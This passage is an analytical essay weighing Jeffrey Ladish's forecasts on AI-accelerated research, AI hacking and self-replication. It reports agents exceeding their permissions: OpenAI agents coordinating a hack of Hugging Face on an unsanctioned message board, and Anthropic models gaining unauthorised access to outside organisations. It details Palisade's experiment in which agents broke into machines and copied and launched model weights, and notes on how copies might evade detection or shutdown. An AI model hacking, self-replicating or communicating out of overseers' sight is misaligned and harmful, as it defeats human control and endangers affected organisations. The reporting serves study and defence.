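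If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, all of the acceleration has to come from better methods. If methods normally account for half of progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they account for two-thirds. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times, which by her square-root rule takes four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

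Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since METR's May review found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people are poor at estimating such things. Still, if Anthropic's methods are improving three times as fast, the worked example was too pessimistic, because no amount of labour could have sped up that project by more than 2.5 times.

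### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*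 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

On November 10 Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

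The announcement slightly strengthens the case that AI is a powerful help to researchers. It is weak evidence that AI is replacing them, because a company can meet the threshold with its researchers still in charge. Anthropic also had an incentive to make its progress look fast. Salvaggio notes that it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, although exaggerating to investors in such a filing is legally risky.

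### OpenAI's research interns

OpenAI's figures are more direct evidence of how far AI is from replacing researchers. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, but people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

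The success rates that OpenAI published in November make the intern sound less independent. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model. Agents like these can save a company a great deal of human time, but it still needs people to check their work. The agents can also be expensive to run, as some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 of computing a day.

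Ladish's remark to TMZ's audience about AI that builds smarter AI likewise described a goal that the companies had not yet reached.

### From a doubling to a runaway

Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation from METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year, because better models will speed up researchers more, which will produce better models sooner. Mowshowitz puts METR's finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Well-informed people had expected much less; Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

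Those forecasts assume that the loop keeps strengthening, whereas METR measured one increase in speed. Cotra partly answers this by arguing that if ideas are getting harder to find, AI must contribute more each month just to sustain the doubled rate, so its help must already be growing. But if that help only kept pace with harder problems, progress would stay at its new speed. Runaway progress would require the rate to keep climbing after 2026 without a matching rise in computing power, and neither METR nor the two companies have shown that.

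## How fast he expects hacking and self-replication to advance

Ladish's forecasts about computer security, the field he knows best, are the easiest of his to check. In April 2024 he told Filan on AXRP that he was much more confident about AI becoming dangerous at hacking than at biology. He said that hacking is all knowledge. Someone who knows where a program's flaw is and how to exploit it needs no laboratory, and an AI system can find out quickly and cheaply whether an attempt worked.

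He expected criminals to make a lot of money from AI phishing by automating the whole job, from researching each target to sending the emails in bulk. He gave no date for this. When Filan asked whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, he answered, "I don't think we know."

Ladish thought much would depend on patching, or installing corrected software. In his first job as a security engineer, he had used scanners that listed the known flaws on thousands of machines. The fixes already existed, but someone had to install each one without breaking anything. An AI system that finds more flaws makes that list longer. He expected Google and Apple to keep up because they were already good at automatic updates. He said slower companies were going to "get wrecked", including the makers of many internet-connected gadgets.

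### Why he came to favour attackers

By early 2025 Ladish was more definite, at least about the near term. In the Docker interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said AI systems were "okay" at hacking but getting better very quickly. To show what the best human hackers could do, he described Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that could take over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

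AI agents have done far better than "okay" at contest puzzles. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes a live competition in which they solved 19 of 20 challenges and matched the top human teams. But each puzzle has a definite answer that someone planted, so the score is weak evidence of how well agents could attack a real company.

Ladish argued that if both sides have the same AI, attackers have the advantage, because they need only one way in and defenders have to close them all. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side's AI has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The defender finds and fixes 18 on average. If the two searches are independent, the attacker still has about an 85% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If only the defender's AI improves, to 99%, that chance falls to about 17%.

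The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Two copies of the same model would tend to miss the same flaws, so their searches wouldn't be independent. In the extreme case, the attacker finds only flaws that the defender has already found, and whoever acts first wins.

Ladish thought defenders had good reason to be slow to patch. He pointed to the security company CrowdStrike, which had sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of computers and delayed flights for days. Defenders can't risk that kind of damage, but attackers can try clumsy methods many times and don't care if the target crashes. Because the models of early 2025 were clumsy, he thought they suited attackers better.

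Docker objected that governments and large companies can afford more computing power, so they can run more copies of a model for longer. Ladish agreed that this could help them. He said that almost all software has flaws, and that most people escape attack mainly because flaws are expensive to find. AI makes finding them cheaper for both attackers and defenders, but defenders must still wait for people to install the fixes.

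### The three periods

Ladish expected attackers to dominate for "one year or whatever". After two to three years, attackers and defenders might start to balance, though he thought attackers would probably still be ahead. After three years or more, AI systems themselves might start to dominate, by which he meant that the greatest danger would come from AI pursuing its own goals without a human attacker directing it.

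Counted from early 2025, Ladish's forecast had attackers ahead until early 2026 and the move towards balance coming between early 2027 and early 2028. December 2026 falls between those periods. But Ladish didn't say how to measure dominance, whether by the number of break-ins, their cost or the damage they do. He also thought attackers would probably still lead in the middle period, so almost any result there would fit his forecast. He was clearer about the order than about the dates. Palisade still expected AI agents to dominate both attack and defence eventually, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* (2026).

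### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Ladish made an exception for cases where defenders have better AI than attackers. He imagined OpenAI building a model with strong security skills and carefully limiting it to legitimate companies. Anthropic did something close to this in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software.

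The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) says the model can find more than ten thousand flaws in networks previously thought to be highly secure. Epoch AI's more measured review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

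This matters for Ladish's exception because defenders mostly need to find flaws and fix them. The ability to exploit flaws helps them decide which are urgent, but it helps attackers more. If Epoch AI is right, the restriction may have hindered attackers more than it helped defenders. Anthropic also soon relaxed it. On June 9 the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If other developers stay on the trend, they should match Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation about seven months after its release.

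Restricting a model to trusted users does not ensure that it is used only for defence. The Council on Foreign Relations also mentions a report that Anthropic had placed engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive operations.

In his May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Ladish gave another reason for doubt, saying that people can still be tricked even if defenders get the best models first. He had worried about this since 2024, when he told Filan that superhuman persuasion might arrive before superhuman hacking. A company could perhaps contain an AI somewhat better than the best human hacker by keeping it on machines with no outside connection, but he knew of no similar protection for the staff who talk to it.

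Within weeks of Epoch AI's review, agents were breaking into real organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agents coordinated the hack on an unsanctioned message board between June 26 and July 13. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during internal testing. The incidents support Ladish's claim that hacking ability was improving quickly, but they don't measure whether attackers were gaining on defenders generally.

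### "One to two more years"

In the Docker interview, Ladish described insecure servers that Palisade had put online as traps for AI agents. The traps had caught a handful, all of them simple programs that seemed to be taking instructions from a model running elsewhere. He guessed that AI systems would be capable of full self-replication in "one to two more years", meaning that something like a future DeepSeek model would copy its own weights around the internet "in order to do sketchy stuff". That would be between early 2026 and early 2027.

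He expected agents that do not copy themselves to cause a lot of trouble before then, and the Hugging Face hack fits that order. A company can cut off an agent that depends on its model. But if a criminal runs an open-weight model on a server abroad, nobody else may be able to stop the agent, even if it never copies itself. Ladish thought such agents would be common "quite soon". That is hard to check because the people running them have good reason to hide.

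### Palisade's May 2026 experiment

Palisade published its own test of self-replication on May 7, 2026, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Ladish was one of the paper's six authors. The researchers gave an agent one machine and told it to break into another, copy over a model's weights and the software that lets the model act as an agent, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered when prompted.

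The agents from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents could not copy theirs, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights on their own systems, so Palisade had these agents install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The headline rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task, but the last column here includes them.

| Model | Weights copied | Success, without refusals | Success, all runs |
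|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
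| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for the Qwen models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In 2023, Ladish and his colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a couple of hundred dollars. Refusals are a more useful barrier in Claude and GPT, whose weights outsiders don't have. The samples are also small. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65 to 90%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the 6% for Opus 4.

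Ladish's forecast was about models copying themselves, so the 33% for Qwen3.6-27B is more relevant than the 81% for Opus 4.6. Qwen3.6-27B was one of the smaller models in the test and ran on a single high-end graphics processor. Qwen3.5-35B, which is larger but a generation older, never succeeded.

Almost all of the rise from 6% to 81% came from models getting better at moving and starting a very large program on an unfamiliar computer, rather than at hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, and Opus 4.5 did so in all 37. Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights, while Opus 4.5 usually copied them but couldn't get the new copy to answer. The targets were too easy to show how much better the newer models had become at breaking in.

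In a separate demonstration, Palisade gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no further human help, with each copy attacking the next target. Palisade then stopped the chain while the last copy was still working.

### From three copies to thirteen thousand

Palisade also built a public simulator that applies its measured success rates and times to an unlimited supply of targets. According to The Decoder, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulation. That figure would be consistent with every copy attacking one new machine every 45 minutes and succeeding 81% of the time. The total would then grow by a factor of 1.81 each round and pass 13,000 after 16 rounds, or twelve hours.

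But in the experiment Opus installed Qwen rather than itself, so the copies would presumably hack only as well as Qwen does. At Qwen3.5-122B's 19% success rate, the same 16 rounds produce about 16 copies. In Palisade's contained tests, that model's success rate fell to 9% on the second target in the chain and 6% on the third, though these targets had different flaws. At 6%, a copy has to attack about 16 machines to produce one more. Palisade called the simulation an upper limit, since a real agent would have to find its own targets and would face much stronger defences.

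### What the experiment left out

Palisade planted one easy flaw in each target and left out the defences a company would normally have. It told the agents to replicate and gave them the target's address. The targets also needed powerful graphics processors and room for a very large file, about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B. Few servers that can be reached from the internet have suitable processors. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers that an agent could break into is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild, but they didn't test that step.

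They also didn't test whether a model would try to replicate without instructions. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which measured a rise in replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

Ladish drew a broader conclusion from the study. Without giving a date, he told The Guardian that we are "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world.

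Some security experts were not alarmed. In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* (2026), Landymore quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought Palisade was probably the first to show an AI model exploiting flaws to copy itself to a new server. But he noted that malicious software has copied itself for decades, and that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network at every step would be very noticeable.

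In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026), Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the more realistic near-term concern was criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. He said a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself yet because it would need too much computing power. Another outside expert, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School, called Palisade's agent "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself), but he thought the speed of improvement was new.

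O'Reilly's objection about file size is strong for an ordinary office network but weaker for companies that run AI models, where large transfers are routine. Those companies are the most likely to own the processors that a copy needs. Air and colleagues also point out that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while a typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder. But the ten-day figure covers intruders in general, and one who moves files this large may be caught much sooner.

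The study comes from Palisade, which Ladish directs, so he helped produce the main evidence for his own forecast. Palisade chose the targets and set the standard for success, and it has an interest in policymakers taking the danger seriously. It also published its code and experiment records, so other researchers can repeat the work. O'Reilly and Watkins questioned how much the results mean outside the laboratory but did not dispute the results themselves.

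### Whether the forecast came true

If self-replication means only copying weights to another machine and running them there, AI could do it around the time Ladish made his forecast. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which an older Qwen model succeeded 70% of the time when it already had access to the target. Ladish presumably meant something harder by "full" self-replication. If breaking into a prepared target is enough, Palisade's Qwen agents met the forecast in May 2026, a little over a year after he made it and well within the time he predicted.

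Ladish's own description of self-replication is more demanding, because it requires a model to copy its weights around the internet for its own purposes or a criminal's. Palisade's chain crossed three continents, but it moved between machines that Palisade had rented, weakened and pointed out to the agent. O'Reilly said in May that, as far as he knew, nobody had achieved self-replication in the wild with a locally run language model. No publicly known case since then meets Ladish's description, including the mid-2026 incidents, because breaking into an organisation is only part of the task.

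In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from spreading across cheap connected devices such as television boxes, the kind of device whose makers Ladish had expected to fall behind on security. One small model got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Small models could complete many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them, whereas GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. The copies might take days to double in number, but they would be hard to stop because there would be no central point to switch off.

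Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reply that the experiments do not show self-replication, because the researchers simplified them and ran the controlling model elsewhere. That is a fair objection to treating the work as a demonstration, but Zhou and Freeman presented it as a forecast. If progress continues at its past rate, they expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 and working replicators to be possible soon afterwards. Ladish's two-year period ends in early 2027.
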